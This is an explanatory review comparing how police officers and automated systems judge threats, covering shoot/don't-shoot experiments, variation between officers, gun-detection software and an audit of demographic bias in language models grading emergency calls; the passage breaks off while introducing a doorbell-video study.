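# Machine and human police judgement of threat: consistency, fatigue and context

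## What it means to judge a person a threat

A threat judgement is a decision about whether a person is likely to cause serious harm, made as a basis for action. Police officers make such judgements at front doors, at traffic stops and in crowds, often within seconds and with little information. For most of the history of policing, people did all of this work. A caller described what he had seen, a dispatcher decided how urgent it sounded, and an officer looked at the person and chose what to do. Software now does parts of it. Some programs search camera images for firearms, some help control-room staff decide where to send officers, and some score people on how likely they are to offend. Comparing officers with these systems is hard because they seldom do the same part of the job.

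### Ability, opportunity and intent

Police trainers commonly divide the judgement into three parts, which Savage (2023), writing for American officers, calls present ability, opportunity and apparent intent. Present ability means that the person has the means and strength to do serious harm. Opportunity means that he is in a position to do it now, near enough to someone and with nothing in between. Apparent intent means that his conduct suggests he is going to do it. The California Legislature's *CA AB392* uses the same three terms to define an imminent threat in the law on deadly force.

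Other trainers use slightly different criteria, though intent is on every list. The Police Executive Research Forum's *Critical Decision-Making Model* (2018), a course for American patrol officers, lists means, ability, opportunity and intent, separating the weapon from the capacity to use it. *Operational Safety Training* (2023), a Scottish police manual from the papers of the Sheku Bayoh public inquiry, lists only capability and intent.

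A man alone at home cutting onions with a kitchen knife has the ability to kill someone but no opportunity, because nobody is within reach. If he holds the same knife in a crowded shopping street, his ability is unchanged and he has many opportunities, but his intent is still unknown. He may have just bought the knife and taken it out of the packet, he may be running from someone who attacked him, he may want to hurt himself, or he may be about to stab the next person he meets.

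A camera above the street can help with the first two questions, because a blade and the distance to the nearest bystander are visible in an image. For the third, it supplies only clues, such as how fast he walks, where he is looking and whether he lowers the knife when someone shouts at him. Both a person at the scene and a program that analyses the video have to infer his intent from those clues.

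The Police Executive Research Forum asks its instructors to stress that officers should consider what a person is doing with a weapon, not just whether one is present. Officers should also distinguish an attack from self-protection, and a determined assailant from someone in a mental health crisis. The Forum warns instructors that some officers find it difficult to accept that the same weapon can pose different threats in different hands. The course also allows only two risk ratings at this stage, high and unknown. An officer who sees no immediate danger probably lacks the information to conclude that the risk is low, and is expected to gather it.

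### Four decisions, from the flag to the use of force

When people say that a computer "identified a threat", they may mean any of four decisions: flagging a person, a scene or a call for somebody's attention; sending officers; stopping or searching someone; or using force. A mistaken flag may waste a few seconds of a reviewer's time, but a mistaken shot can kill someone, so it makes little sense to require the same certainty for all four.

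Software does much of the flagging. In visual gun detection, a program searches ordinary security camera footage and sends an alert when it finds an object that looks like a firearm. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes how this works in Gun Detect, a product of the Virginia company Omnilert. The program picks out a possible weapon and estimates the likelihood of a threat. If the estimate reaches a set level, the company's monitoring staff look at the images (human review) before passing the alert to the school's security personnel. School officials then decide whether they need the police, although the system can also notify designated officers. The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, connected Gun Detect to more than 7,000 cameras.

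Staff at ZeroEyes, another company in the business, likewise examine each image before they notify the police. In KTNV's *Las Vegas private school adds AI gun detection technology to campus security*, a ZeroEyes executive said the company had sent clients about 4,000 alerts so far in 2026, of which more than 160 (about one in 25) led police to apprehend someone. These are the company's own figures. They suggest that most alerts do not lead police to apprehend anyone, but those alerts were not necessarily mistakes, since police may not detain anyone even when the gun is real.

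Software mostly plays an advisory role in decisions to send officers. In March, Karanasios (2026) reported in *Will AI tools make better police officers?* that control-room staff in England were using a program called Untrite Thrive to help them allocate resources, and that Avon and Somerset Police were using Qlik Sense to monitor how likely people were to offend. Fraser Sampson, a former UK commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, argued in *Should police AI have discretion?* (2025) that allocating responses to incidents involves no discretionary use of power over anybody, whereas a street search does. This distinction seems less clear when the incident is a report of a gun, because the officers who arrive will be expecting one.

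Officers still decide whom to stop and search, though software can give them a reason to do it. For example, seven forces in England and Wales run vans with live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Officers also decide whether to use force, leaving aside armed police robots and drones, which belong with the arguments about keeping human judgement involved. Sampson wrote in May 2025 that police were not yet using AI to take active tactical decisions. In Karanasios's later account of English forces, all the tools inform a person's decision, and the National Police Chiefs' Council has a covenant under which AI is to support human judgement, not replace it.

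### Hits, misses and the threshold

An officer or a machine judging whether a person is a threat can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is treating a harmless person as a threat, and a miss is treating a dangerous person as harmless. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, classifies these errors alongside the two correct outcomes, which are treating a dangerous person as a threat and a harmless person as harmless.

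| | The person is a threat | The person is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judged a threat | Hit (+10) | False alarm (−20) |
| Judged harmless | Miss (−40) | Correct rejection (+5) |

The points in brackets come from the shoot/don't-shoot task, the usual laboratory stand-in for a police shooting. A participant watches street scenes on a screen until a man appears holding an object, then has less than a second to press "Shoot" if it is a gun or "Don't Shoot" if it is a phone or a wallet. Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017) used this points scale in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*. It is meant to partly reflect the stakes for a real officer.

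Two properties of the judge, human or machine, determine how often a judgement falls in each box. Sensitivity is how well the judge tells threats from non-threats. The threshold is how much evidence the judge requires before calling someone a threat. In a simple model, every person in view gives an impression of danger, weak or strong. Dangerous people give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, so the judge has to set the threshold somewhere in the overlap. Lowering it catches more dangerous people but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires a change that makes the groups easier to tell apart, such as better light or a closer look.

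Where to draw the line depends on the penalty for each error. Suppose a participant puts the chance of a gun at *p*. Under the points in the table, shooting scores 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) on average and holding fire scores −40*p* + 5(1 − *p*), so shooting scores higher whenever *p* is above one third. The scoring therefore favours shooting some men who are probably unarmed. Swapping the two penalties raises the break-even point to 60 per cent, even though the participant's eyesight is unchanged.

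Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018), in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, produced such a trade-off in police officers. They recruited 102 officers from a large Midwestern department and analysed the results of 100, leaving out two who had responded carelessly. Some of the officers, chosen at random, were given a short description before each man appeared in the task. On half the trials the description also covered whether he was armed, and it was right about this three times out of four. When officers were told nothing about a weapon, they failed to shoot 25.0 per cent of the armed men and shot 13.3 per cent of the unarmed ones. When they were told the man was armed, they failed to shoot 14.5 per cent of the armed men and shot 21.7 per cent of the unarmed ones.

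The usual index of sensitivity, *d*′, converts the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into distances on the normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. For these averages, it is about 1.79 without the warning and 1.84 with it. With the warning, the officers told guns from phones about as well as they did without it, but they were more ready to shoot.

The same arithmetic applies to gun detectors. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that 99 per cent of the alerts in Baltimore County's schools were false positives, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* (2026). A higher threshold would reduce false positives, but the detector would miss more guns. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported that one school had switched off a different system because it kept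 mistaking everyday items for guns. Switching it off ended the false alarms but also meant the system would detect no guns.

Officers' sensitivity seems to depend partly on where they look. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a 2026 scoping review, covers 15 eye-tracking studies, nine of which used some form of the shoot/don't-shoot task. It finds that accurate decisions, both to shoot and to hold fire, are associated with quick and precise attention to what matters in the scene. In one study, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect had increased the share of their gaze on the object in his hand from 18 to 71 per cent.

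All these error rates share a limitation, because the laboratory task defines every man with a gun as a threat and a gun detector works on the same assumption. Both assess only a man's ability to do harm. Even a program that detected every gun could not determine what an armed man intended to do, or whether he was the attacker or the shopkeeper.

### How a decision to shoot builds up

In signal detection theory, the judge takes a single look and compares what they see with a threshold. The theory does not account for time, which officers are usually short of. Pleskac and colleagues therefore used a drift diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until there is enough to act on.

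The participant begins somewhere between two thresholds, one for "Shoot" and one for "Don't Shoot". Each moment of looking adds a small, noisy piece of evidence, which pushes the running total towards one threshold or the other. The participant acts when the total reaches a threshold. The starting point is any readiness to shoot before the evidence comes in. The drift rate, δ, is the average strength of the evidence per unit of time, and the separation between the thresholds, α, is how much evidence the participant requires. A fourth quantity is the time spent taking in the image and pressing the button.

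If the decision process starts midway between the thresholds and the noise is scaled to one, the chance of an error is 1/(1 + e^(αδ)), where α is the distance between the thresholds and δ is the strength of the evidence for the right answer. If αδ is 2, the participant is wrong about 12 per cent of the time; if it is 1, about 27 per cent. Halving the strength of the evidence therefore raises the error rate as much as halving the distance between the thresholds. Applying this to police in *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making*, Harman, Zhang and Greening (2019) noted that two people can reach similar decisions in different ways, one gathering evidence slowly against a low threshold and the other quickly against a high one. Presumably they would need different training.

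Time pressure raises errors because participants have to decide on less evidence. Pleskac and colleagues compared separate groups of students under different deadlines. With 750 milliseconds to respond, students shot 12 per cent of the unarmed men and failed to shoot 9 per cent of the armed ones, when the objects were clear. With 630 milliseconds, they shot between 28 and 31 per cent of the unarmed men and failed to shoot between 22 and 24 per cent of the armed ones. The groups differed in more than the deadline, so it is uncertain how much of the gap was due to the deadline. Across four such studies, though, shorter deadlines went with closer decision thresholds, meaning that students needed less evidence before responding, and with weaker evidence per unit of time.

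The drift diffusion model can also separate effects that signal detection theory combines. When Pleskac and colleagues blurred the objects in the pictures, misses rose from 9 to 13 per cent and false alarms fell from 12 to 10 per cent. In a signal detection analysis, this appears as a higher threshold for shooting, as if blur had made people cautious. In the drift diffusion model, it appears as a change in the evidence, because a blurred gun gives less reason to shoot.

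Johnson and colleagues expected that telling officers to expect an armed man would shift their starting point towards shooting, but it shifted the other way. On this account, the warning instead pushed officers towards firing by changing how they read the object in the man's hand. They gathered evidence for shooting faster when he held a gun, and gathered evidence for not shooting more slowly when he held something harmless.

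The newest test of the model on police was more realistic than the earlier button-pressing task. In *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* (Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), 659 Milwaukee officers responded to video scenarios with a realistic handgun. Officers mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed White ones, but only when the suspects were not behaving antagonistically. In the model, this difference came from the evidence officers gathered once the object was visible. In the button-pressing task, race instead affected the starting point, or initial readiness to shoot, of officers who received no description, and did not affect the evidence they gathered. It is therefore too early to say at which step race enters an officer's decision. The type of scenario and the suspect's behaviour had the largest influence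 in the simulator, and they affected officers' initial readiness to shoot. Officers seem to have been forming a view of what the suspect meant to do before they could see what he was holding.

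## Consistency: how far officers differ on the same case

Two officers who watch the same man may form different views of what he intends. Consistency means giving the same answer to cases that are alike in every relevant respect. It is different from accuracy, because a control room that graded every call as an emergency would be consistent but usually wrong.

Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Officers may differ from one another because one is stricter in general or reacts more strongly to one kind of case, such as a drunk man who argues. A single officer may also be inconsistent, and judge a man dangerous on Friday night when he would have left him alone on Monday morning.

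Officers can treat groups unequally without any such variation. If every officer in a department needs less evidence to shoot a Black man than a White one, and needs the same amount every day, nobody will notice a disagreement. The officers are still inconsistent by the definition above, since race should not matter, but their error is a bias because it always favors the same group. Fairness between groups therefore needs a separate check, even when officers agree.

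### When consistency helps

A common measure of error is the mean squared error. It takes the difference between each judgement and the truth, squares it and averages the results. It splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements, or how far they typically spread around their own average. Each judge's error equals the average error plus that judge's distance from the average judgement. Those distances add up to zero, so the cross terms vanish from the average squared error, which therefore equals bias squared plus noise squared.

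Suppose the true chance that a man will hurt someone is 0.2, and five officers put it at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A machine gives the same figure every time it assesses him.

| Judge | Bias | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five officers, 0 to 0.4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Machine that always says 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Machine that always says 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 |

The machine that says 0.5 is perfectly consistent, and its error is more than four times the officers'. The one that says 0.25 has an eighth of their error. Against these five officers, a machine with a fixed answer does better only if that answer is within about 0.14 of the truth, so consistency helps only when the common answer is nearly right. (Real software does not always repeat itself either, and language models in particular can vary.)

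The same holds for actions. Suppose the figures were estimates of the chance that the man has a gun in the shoot/don't-shoot task, where the scoring favours shooting only if that chance is above one third. One officer in five would shoot him by mistake. The machine that outputs 0.5 would shoot him every time, while the one that outputs 0.25 never would.

A researcher, though, sees only whether each man went on to hurt someone, not his true chance of 0.2 of doing so. Over many such men, scoring the judges against those outcomes adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to everyone's error, so the officers score 0.18 and the better machine 0.1625. The gap between them hasn't changed, but it is now small compared with the error that no judge could avoid, so detecting it would take many cases. Noise is easier to measure than bias, because it requires only that several people judge the same case.

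### One scenario, 122 officers

In *A Reasonable Officer*, Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues (2022) put 122 serving officers from a large Canadian force, one at a time, through the same staged emergency. A dispatcher sent each officer to an apartment where, according to the caller, a man had been drinking heavily and had broken his probation. A bystander opened the door, said that the man had committed an assault and demanded that the officer remove him. The man was sitting at a table with a partly hidden knife on it. He drew the knife, held it to his own throat and threatened to kill himself. Whatever the officer said or did, the man eventually threw the knife on the floor.

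A little later the man pulled out a gun and fired at the officer, who shot back. The guns fired laser pulses, and officers wore a belt that gave them a shock when the man hit them. While the man acted out a chest wound, the bystander quickly pulled out a phone, pointed it and said he was filming. Officers' heart rates peaked at an average of about 150 beats a minute during the confrontation.

The officers had good reason to shoot the man once he opened fire. Baldwin and colleagues counted it as a lethal-force error to shoot him while he was threatening only himself with the knife, or to shoot the bystander with the phone. Thirty-four officers (27.9 per cent) made at least one of these errors. Nine made only the first error, 20 made only the second, and five made both.

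The officers who shot the man with the knife misjudged the threat from a real weapon, since he had shown no intent to use it on anyone else. Those who shot the bystander apparently mistook a phone for a gun, seconds after someone had fired at them. Two officers picked at random would have treated the man with the knife differently about one time in five, and the bystander about one time in three. Five officers made both errors. About three would have done so if the errors were unrelated, so this is only weak evidence that some officers are generally quicker to shoot.

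Baldwin and colleagues ranked the officers on eight levels of training, from basic courses to the tactical team. Better-trained officers handled the scenario better overall, with average ratings rising from 50 per cent for those with basic training to 74 per cent for the tactical officers. But the odds of shooting the man with the knife also rose, by 37 per cent with each extra level of training and by 12 per cent with each extra year of service. Neither training nor service predicted who would shoot the bystander.

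Baldwin and colleagues suggest that training may have taught officers a rule of thumb that links a weapon to lethal force, which they then applied to a man who was a danger only to himself. This is plausible, but the evidence for the pattern is weak. Only 14 officers shot him, and the analysis used those shootings to estimate the effects of training, service and stress together. A 37 per cent increase in the odds of shooting per level of training compounds to about nine times the odds between the lowest level and the highest, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost no difference to more than 80 times.

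The experts who marked the officers' performance also disagreed. Two use-of-force instructors scored each recording separately, without any danger or time pressure. Their agreement was fairly good on two of the three rating scales (intraclass correlations of about 0.75, where 1 would be perfect) but only 0.52 on the other. A third instructor settled the differences. When an officer's conduct is reviewed, the judgement may therefore also depend on who reviews it.

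Baldwin and colleagues designed the scenario to be hard and sent each officer in without backup, so the 27.9 per cent figure is not an estimate of the rate of wrongful shootings on the street. The force averages 21 shootings a year, or one in roughly 130,000 incidents. The case also varied a little between officers, because those who talked for longer or stood somewhere else faced a slightly different scene by the end.

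### The same officer on another day

Each officer went through the Canadian scenario once. An officer who shot the bystander might have held fire a week later, so the results cannot show how much of the variation comes from differences between officers and how much from the same officer deciding differently on different occasions.

Di Nota, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Considering Objective and Subjective Measures for Police Use of Force Evaluation*, followed 57 officers from a Canadian city force for 18 months. They tested the officers before and after a four-day course and again 6, 12 and 18 months later. Each test included three decisions on whether to shoot. The officers got between 94.7 and 99.1 per cent of these right, with no significant change over time. Instructors' ratings of their situation awareness, meaning how well they noticed and responded to events, varied much more. The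 average rose from 66 per cent before the course to 80 per cent after it, fell to 68 per cent at six months and reached 89 per cent at 18 months.

These officers look far more reliable than those in Baldwin's scenario, but some of the difference comes from how the results are counted. An officer who gets each decision right 94.7 per cent of the time still has about a 15 per cent chance of making at least one error in three decisions. Individual officers may also have been less consistent than the steady average suggests, since different people may have made the few errors each time. The scenarios changed from test to test and many officers missed some of the later ones, so the swings in situation awareness may partly reflect differences in the scenarios, the instructors or who attended.

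A clean test of consistency would give the same officer the same case twice, but people remember a scenario in which a man pulls a gun on them. Researchers can avoid this problem with the shoot/don't-shoot task, in which each participant judges about 100 similar images in one sitting. Some have used the task to study lack of sleep, but most studies of rested participants are about race.

### Race in the shoot/don't-shoot task

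*Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2007) compared 124 Denver police officers and 113 officers from 14 states with 127 civilians recruited at Denver's vehicle licensing offices. Everyone had 850 milliseconds to respond to each of 100 images. The images showed 25 Black and 25 White men, each once with a gun and once with a harmless object. A smaller follow-up with 31 Denver officers and 45 civilians cut the limit to 630 milliseconds. The table shows approximate false-alarm rates, calculated from each group's average sensitivity and threshold, and leaves out trials on which people ran out of time.

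| Group and time limit | Unarmed Black men shot | Unarmed White men shot |
|---|---|---|
| Denver civilians, 850 ms | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Denver officers, 850 ms | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Officers from 14 states, 850 ms | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Denver civilians, 630 ms | 35% | 29% |
| Denver officers, 630 ms | 13% | 17% |

Officers distinguished guns from harmless objects better than civilians did, and their advantage grew under time pressure. Civilians set a lower threshold for shooting Black men than for shooting White men, while officers showed little or no such difference.

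The evidence that officers are less biased than civilians is weaker than the table suggests. The difference between the groups in how race affected the threshold was not statistically significant in the larger experiment (p = 0.16) or the smaller one (p = 0.059), though it came close in the smaller. Denver's officers also leaned slightly towards shooting Black men at 850 milliseconds, though this may have been chance.

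Race affected the officers' speed as much as it did the civilians'. All three groups in the larger experiment took 13 to 16 milliseconds longer to decide not to shoot an unarmed Black man than an unarmed White one, and shot armed Black men 8 to 12 milliseconds sooner than armed White men. The effect was stronger among officers who served in large cities or reported more violent crime in their districts. In *The World Is Not Black and White*, Sadler, Correll and colleagues also found anti-Black bias in the response times of both officers and students when the task included other ethnic groups. Correll and colleagues think that officers have the same stereotypes in mind as everyone else, and that training helps them keep those stereotypes from determining whether they shoot.

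They tested this idea by having 58 students play the game twice on one day and twice more 48 hours later. In the first round each day, the students set a lower threshold for Black men. The difference disappeared by the second round but returned at the start of the next session. A person's bias can evidently change within half an hour, so a single test may be a poor guide to how that person will behave next week. Practice may also stop helping when people are distracted. CU Boulder's *Psychologists explore cops' decision to shoot* (2021) reports that taxing participants' working memory erased the benefits of practice.

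Later experiments have not settled whether officers' decisions are biased. In *Shooter biases and stereotypes among police and civilians*, Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2023) registered their plans in advance and tested police and civilians with time limits of 630 and 850 milliseconds. They found no racial bias in either group at the shorter limit, but at the longer one both groups showed bias in their errors and their threshold for shooting, as well as in their speed. On this evidence, police training does not reliably remove bias from the decision itself.

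More realistic equipment has not produced agreement either. In *The Reverse Racism Effect* (2016), James, James and Vila tested 80 patrol officers in lifelike deadly-force simulators, because they thought pressing a button in response to a photograph was too unlike police work to show how officers behave in the field. The officers were less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed White ones, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. The Milwaukee officers in the 2025 simulator study erred in the opposite direction, though only with suspects who were not antagonistic. Replication Index's *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias* (2025) points out that the team collected those data in 2017. In 2019, two of its members, Johnson and Cesario, published two papers that stressed the absence of systematic racial disparities in police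 shootings, one of which they later retracted.

Psychologists also disagree about whether any of these tasks can explain who gets shot in real life. Cesario (2022), in *What can experimental studies of bias tell us about real-world group disparities?*, argued that they cannot, because experimenters usually show untrained people a set of men who differ only in race and leave out most of the information an officer would have. Some laboratory evidence supports this argument. Harman and colleagues recount that giving participants the kind of information found in a dispatch call removed the race difference from their decisions.

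Jasperse, Stillerman and Amodio (2022) accept that the experiments leave out real-world context, but expect the missing context to make bias worse because it includes institutional biases as well as those of individuals. Whether context reduces or worsens bias depends on where an officer's information comes from. An accurate description of a man gives an officer something better than race to go on. But if callers are quicker to report Black men as armed, an officer who relies on the dispatcher will treat them as more dangerous even if he has no bias of his own. An experiment that makes the description equally accurate for both races cannot detect this.

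### Which officer answers the call

Field records avoid the complaint about realism, but they rarely show two officers handling the same case separately. Weisburst (2024), in *Whose help is on the way?*, addressed this problem statistically, using nearly 2 million emergency calls in Dallas between June 2014 and January 2019, which more than 1,600 officers answered. She estimated each officer's tendency to make arrests, after adjusting for the type and urgency of the call, the place, the shift and how many colleagues attended. An officer with few calls can look extreme by chance, so she moved the estimates for such officers towards the average.

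The likelihood of an arrest depended heavily on which officer responded to the call. An officer one standard deviation above average in their tendency to arrest made one more arrest per 100 calls than the average of 2.6, an increase of about 40 per cent. That is about the same as the difference between a high-priority call about a major disturbance and a low-priority call about criminal mischief.

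Weisburst also reports that differences between officers account for only 0.5 per cent of the total variance in arrests. The share is small because arrests are rare and nothing in the records predicts most of them. One extra arrest per 100 calls is a lot compared with the average of 2.6, but very little compared with the unpredictability of any single call. Officers accounted for 20 per cent of the variance that her model could explain, more than the police beat the call came from.

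Use of force is more relevant here than arrest, because many arrests involve no threat judgement. Officers with a high tendency to arrest were also more likely to use force when they made an arrest. An increase of one standard deviation in that tendency was associated with an 11 to 17 per cent higher rate of force. The share of their arrests that included a charge of resisting or evading arrest was 44 per cent higher. Such a charge may mean that the officer, the civilian or both escalated the encounter.

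An arrest was 21 per cent less likely with an officer of ten years' service than with one of five. Longer-serving officers in Baldwin's scenario were more likely to shoot the man with the knife, but the two findings are compatible because an officer can be slow to arrest people and still react badly to a knife.

Officers in Dallas can sometimes volunteer for calls, and those who like making arrests might choose calls likely to lead to one. Weisburst therefore repeated the analysis on urgent calls, and on calls that came in when few officers were free, since officers have less choice in both situations. The differences between officers hardly changed. She also reassigned the calls at random to imaginary officers 100 times, to see how much officers would appear to differ by chance alone. The real officers differed far more than the imaginary ones.

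### When officers have reason to differ

Police can reasonably defend some of this variation. An officer at the door may smell alcohol, recognise the man from last month or notice that his wife stops talking when he comes in. The dispatch record may include none of this, so two officers who respond differently to calls that look identical in a database may both be right. A researcher who counts every such difference as noise will overstate how inconsistent officers are.

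This defence works better for a single call than for an officer's whole record. The Dallas data average about 1,900 responses per officer. If dispatchers send officers without regard to these hidden facts, each officer should meet roughly the same mix of drunk men, familiar faces and frightened wives. The hidden facts then can't explain why one officer consistently arrests more people than another, unless some officers are better at noticing them.

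Conviction rates can partly test whether officers who arrest more people are picking up evidence that their colleagues miss. If they are, the share of their arrests that end in conviction need not fall. If they only have a lower threshold, they will be adding weaker cases, and the share should fall. In Dallas, officers with a high tendency to arrest had a higher share of convictions for misdemeanours and about the same share for felonies, which is some evidence that they do pick up more. But Weisburst warns that courts often deal with misdemeanours hastily, and convictions can't be used to tell whether officers wrongly left other people alone or whether the extra force was necessary.

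A study could more directly separate disagreement caused by missing information from noise. Researchers would show recordings of real encounters to many officers, each working alone, and ask how dangerous the person seemed. They would then give everyone the facts that the officer at the scene had noticed and ask again. If the answers converged, the officers had disagreed mostly because they lacked information. Any remaining disagreement would be noise, at least where the added facts were complete. Including some of the same recordings in another session weeks later would show how much of that noise came from individual officers judging the same recording differently each time.

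The researchers would also need to know what each person went on to do, because officers who agree can all be wrong. The officer at the scene would have to record his observations before learning how the encounter ended, since it is easy to find good reasons for a decision once it has turned out well.

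## Consistency in automated systems

Testing the same judge twice on the same case is difficult with officers but easy with software. A researcher can submit one recording a thousand times and compare the outputs. Consistency involves three properties, and a system can have one without the others. People often confuse them when they expect all the outputs to match and conclude that machines treat like cases alike.

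Repeatability means that the same input gives the same output. Robustness means that a trivial change to the input, such as a different greeting at the start of an emergency call, leaves the output unchanged. Group neutrality means that the output stays the same when only the person's race, sex or religion changes.

### What a fixed rule guarantees

Suppose a police force scores people for risk by giving one point for each arrest in the past five years and two points for being under 25. This rule is repeatable, since the same record gives the same score whoever is on shift. It is less robust to small changes in a person's details. A man with three arrests in that period scores five on the day before his 25th birthday and three the next day. If officers visit everyone who scores four or more, he drops off their list overnight, although he is no less dangerous.

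Group neutrality is harder to check. Race does not appear in the rule, so changing the race on a man's record would not affect his score. But if officers arrest Black men for conduct they would overlook in White men, a Black man will have more arrests on his record than a White man who behaved identically. The score also reflects differences between officers like those Weisburst found in Dallas, so two men who behaved identically could get different scores only because different officers came to the door.

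Repeatability also doesn't prevent mistakes. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) shows a detector labelling a student's book as a gun, an error that disappeared once the software also used the position of his body. The original detector would presumably have made the same error if given the same image again. A security camera almost never records the same image twice, because people move and the light changes, so robustness to such changes matters more for a gun detector than repeatability.

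### Why a language model's answer can change

A language model, which produces text from text or images, can lack all three properties. It calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), then picks one token. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they sum to one.

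A model grading an emergency call might give a 60 per cent probability to "urgent" and 40 per cent to "routine". At a temperature of 1, it picks "urgent" 60 per cent of the time, and two runs on the same call disagree 48 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 raises the chance of "urgent" to 88 per cent and reduces disagreement between two runs to about 21 per cent. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick "urgent".

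Temperature zero does not guarantee this. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, explain that computers round when they do arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends partly on which other requests the processor is handling at the time. When they ran four small models repeatedly, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. A call that the model grades with near certainty should therefore get the same grade each time. If two grades are almost tied, the result could depend on the other requests being processed.

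An agency can reduce this problem if it controls its equipment. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes software that makes the outputs identical down to the last bit, even when the processor handles different mixes of requests. An agency that rents a model over the internet has less control. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models on grammar and translation, notes that some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of zero.

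A model that always gives the same transcript the same grade can still be sensitive to irrelevant wording. Every word affects the probabilities, including the caller's greeting, so when two grades are almost equally probable, a different greeting may change which one is more probable. The model can also be biased between groups, because it learns from human writing, which associates some groups with crime more than others.

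The model may also change. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, OpenAI warns its customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. Companies also replace their models, sometimes within months. A police force that tests a model in January and uses its successor in June no longer knows how consistent its system is.

### Eleven language models grade police calls

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of these properties in policing, in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*. They gave 11 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, invented transcripts of emergency calls. Each model had to reply with one of five grades adapted from a dispatch system that American call centres use. The lowest, OMEGA, means no officer needs to attend. DELTA means officers are needed immediately, and ECHO,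 the highest, is for rare dangers that need specialists.

The researchers wrote 15 scenarios, five each for religious appearance, gender and race, with two versions of each. In the religion scenarios, one version mentioned a turban, hijab, kufi or Muslim name and the other did not. In the race scenarios, the caller either described the suspect as a Black man or did not mention race. In the gender scenarios, the caller, victim or suspect was a woman in one version and a man in the other. Everything else stayed the same. Each model graded each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin Chinese, for a total of 19,800 grades.

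To measure bias, Guey and colleagues numbered the grades from 1 to 5 and subtracted the average grade for one version from the average for the other. They did this separately for each model, scenario and language, giving 330 differences. They then averaged the sizes of these differences, ignoring their signs. An average of 0.2 would result if the changed detail moved one call in five by one grade.

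In the six scenarios where violence was in progress, such as a stabbing or a street fight, the average difference was 0.015. The models graded nearly all of these calls DELTA, whoever was involved. In the other nine scenarios, which were ambiguous and included a man loitering by a monument and a bag left in a subway station, the average difference was 0.207. Thirty-four of the 330 differences were half a grade or more, all of them in the ambiguous scenarios.

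| What changed | English | Mandarin | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 | 0.193 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 | 0.117 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 | 0.082 |

The models showed about twice as much gender bias in Mandarin as in English, and about twice as much racial bias in English as in Mandarin, so testing in only one language would have understated one of the two. DeepSeek's average difference was 0.269, eight times that of Llama 4 Maverick.

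The direction of the bias depended on the story. When the man who left a bag in the subway appeared to be Muslim, nine of the 11 models graded the English call as more urgent on average. When the man loitering by the monument appeared to be Muslim, Claude's average grade fell by 1.7 in English and 2.0 in Mandarin. When a caller said that a Black man had followed her home, the English call's grade was 0.22 lower on average across the models. A lower grade is bad for the caller if she is in danger. Guey and colleagues suggest that developers may have over-corrected for racial stereotypes, but they can't test this with their data.

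The audit also found that a model's grades for the same version of a call could vary, even at temperature zero. Each transcript began and ended with one of ten pairs of stock phrases, such as "Hi, can you hear me?" and "Okay, that is all," and Guey and colleagues attribute the variation to these phrases. Some of it may have come from rounding, but neither rounding nor a stock phrase is a good reason to send officers sooner.

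The contrast between 0.015 and 0.207 calls for caution. Guey and colleagues introduce the two groups of scenarios when they present the results, and describe them partly by how much bias each showed, so a large contrast was bound to appear. The split does match the content of the calls, though, since the six low-bias scenarios are the ones with an attack or a hostage-taking under way. The measure also ignores the sign of each difference, so chance differences add to the average instead of cancelling out, and they could add more where the grades varied more.

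The comparisons are also imperfect. A caller who says "a Black man" gives a fuller description than one who says "a man", and the added detail might itself affect how urgent the call seems. A better test of race would also include a caller who says "a White man". The Mandarin transcripts used Chinese street names and institutions, so some of the difference between the languages may come from the setting. It is also debatable whether a woman followed home at night should get the same grade as a man, because the risk to her may be greater.

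Fifteen invented calls can show that a bias exists but not how common it is. Real callers shout, contradict themselves and break off, and a dispatcher can ask them questions, which the models could not do. Nobody responded to the invented calls, so no outcome shows which grade was right. Human dispatchers did not grade the same transcripts, so the audit cannot show whether they would have been more consistent. Dispatchers also have more trouble with unclear calls. In a study of 515,155 police calls that Guey and colleagues cite, classifications were accurate for 93 per cent of incidents in progress and 83 per cent of the others.

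### Home-security videos and the decision to call the police

In an earlier experiment, reported in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) used 928 real videos that people had shared from their Amazon Ring doorbell cameras. Each showed one person near a home. Human annotators judged that about 39 per cent showed a theft or break-in and that the rest showed ordinary visits, such as someone waiting at the door.

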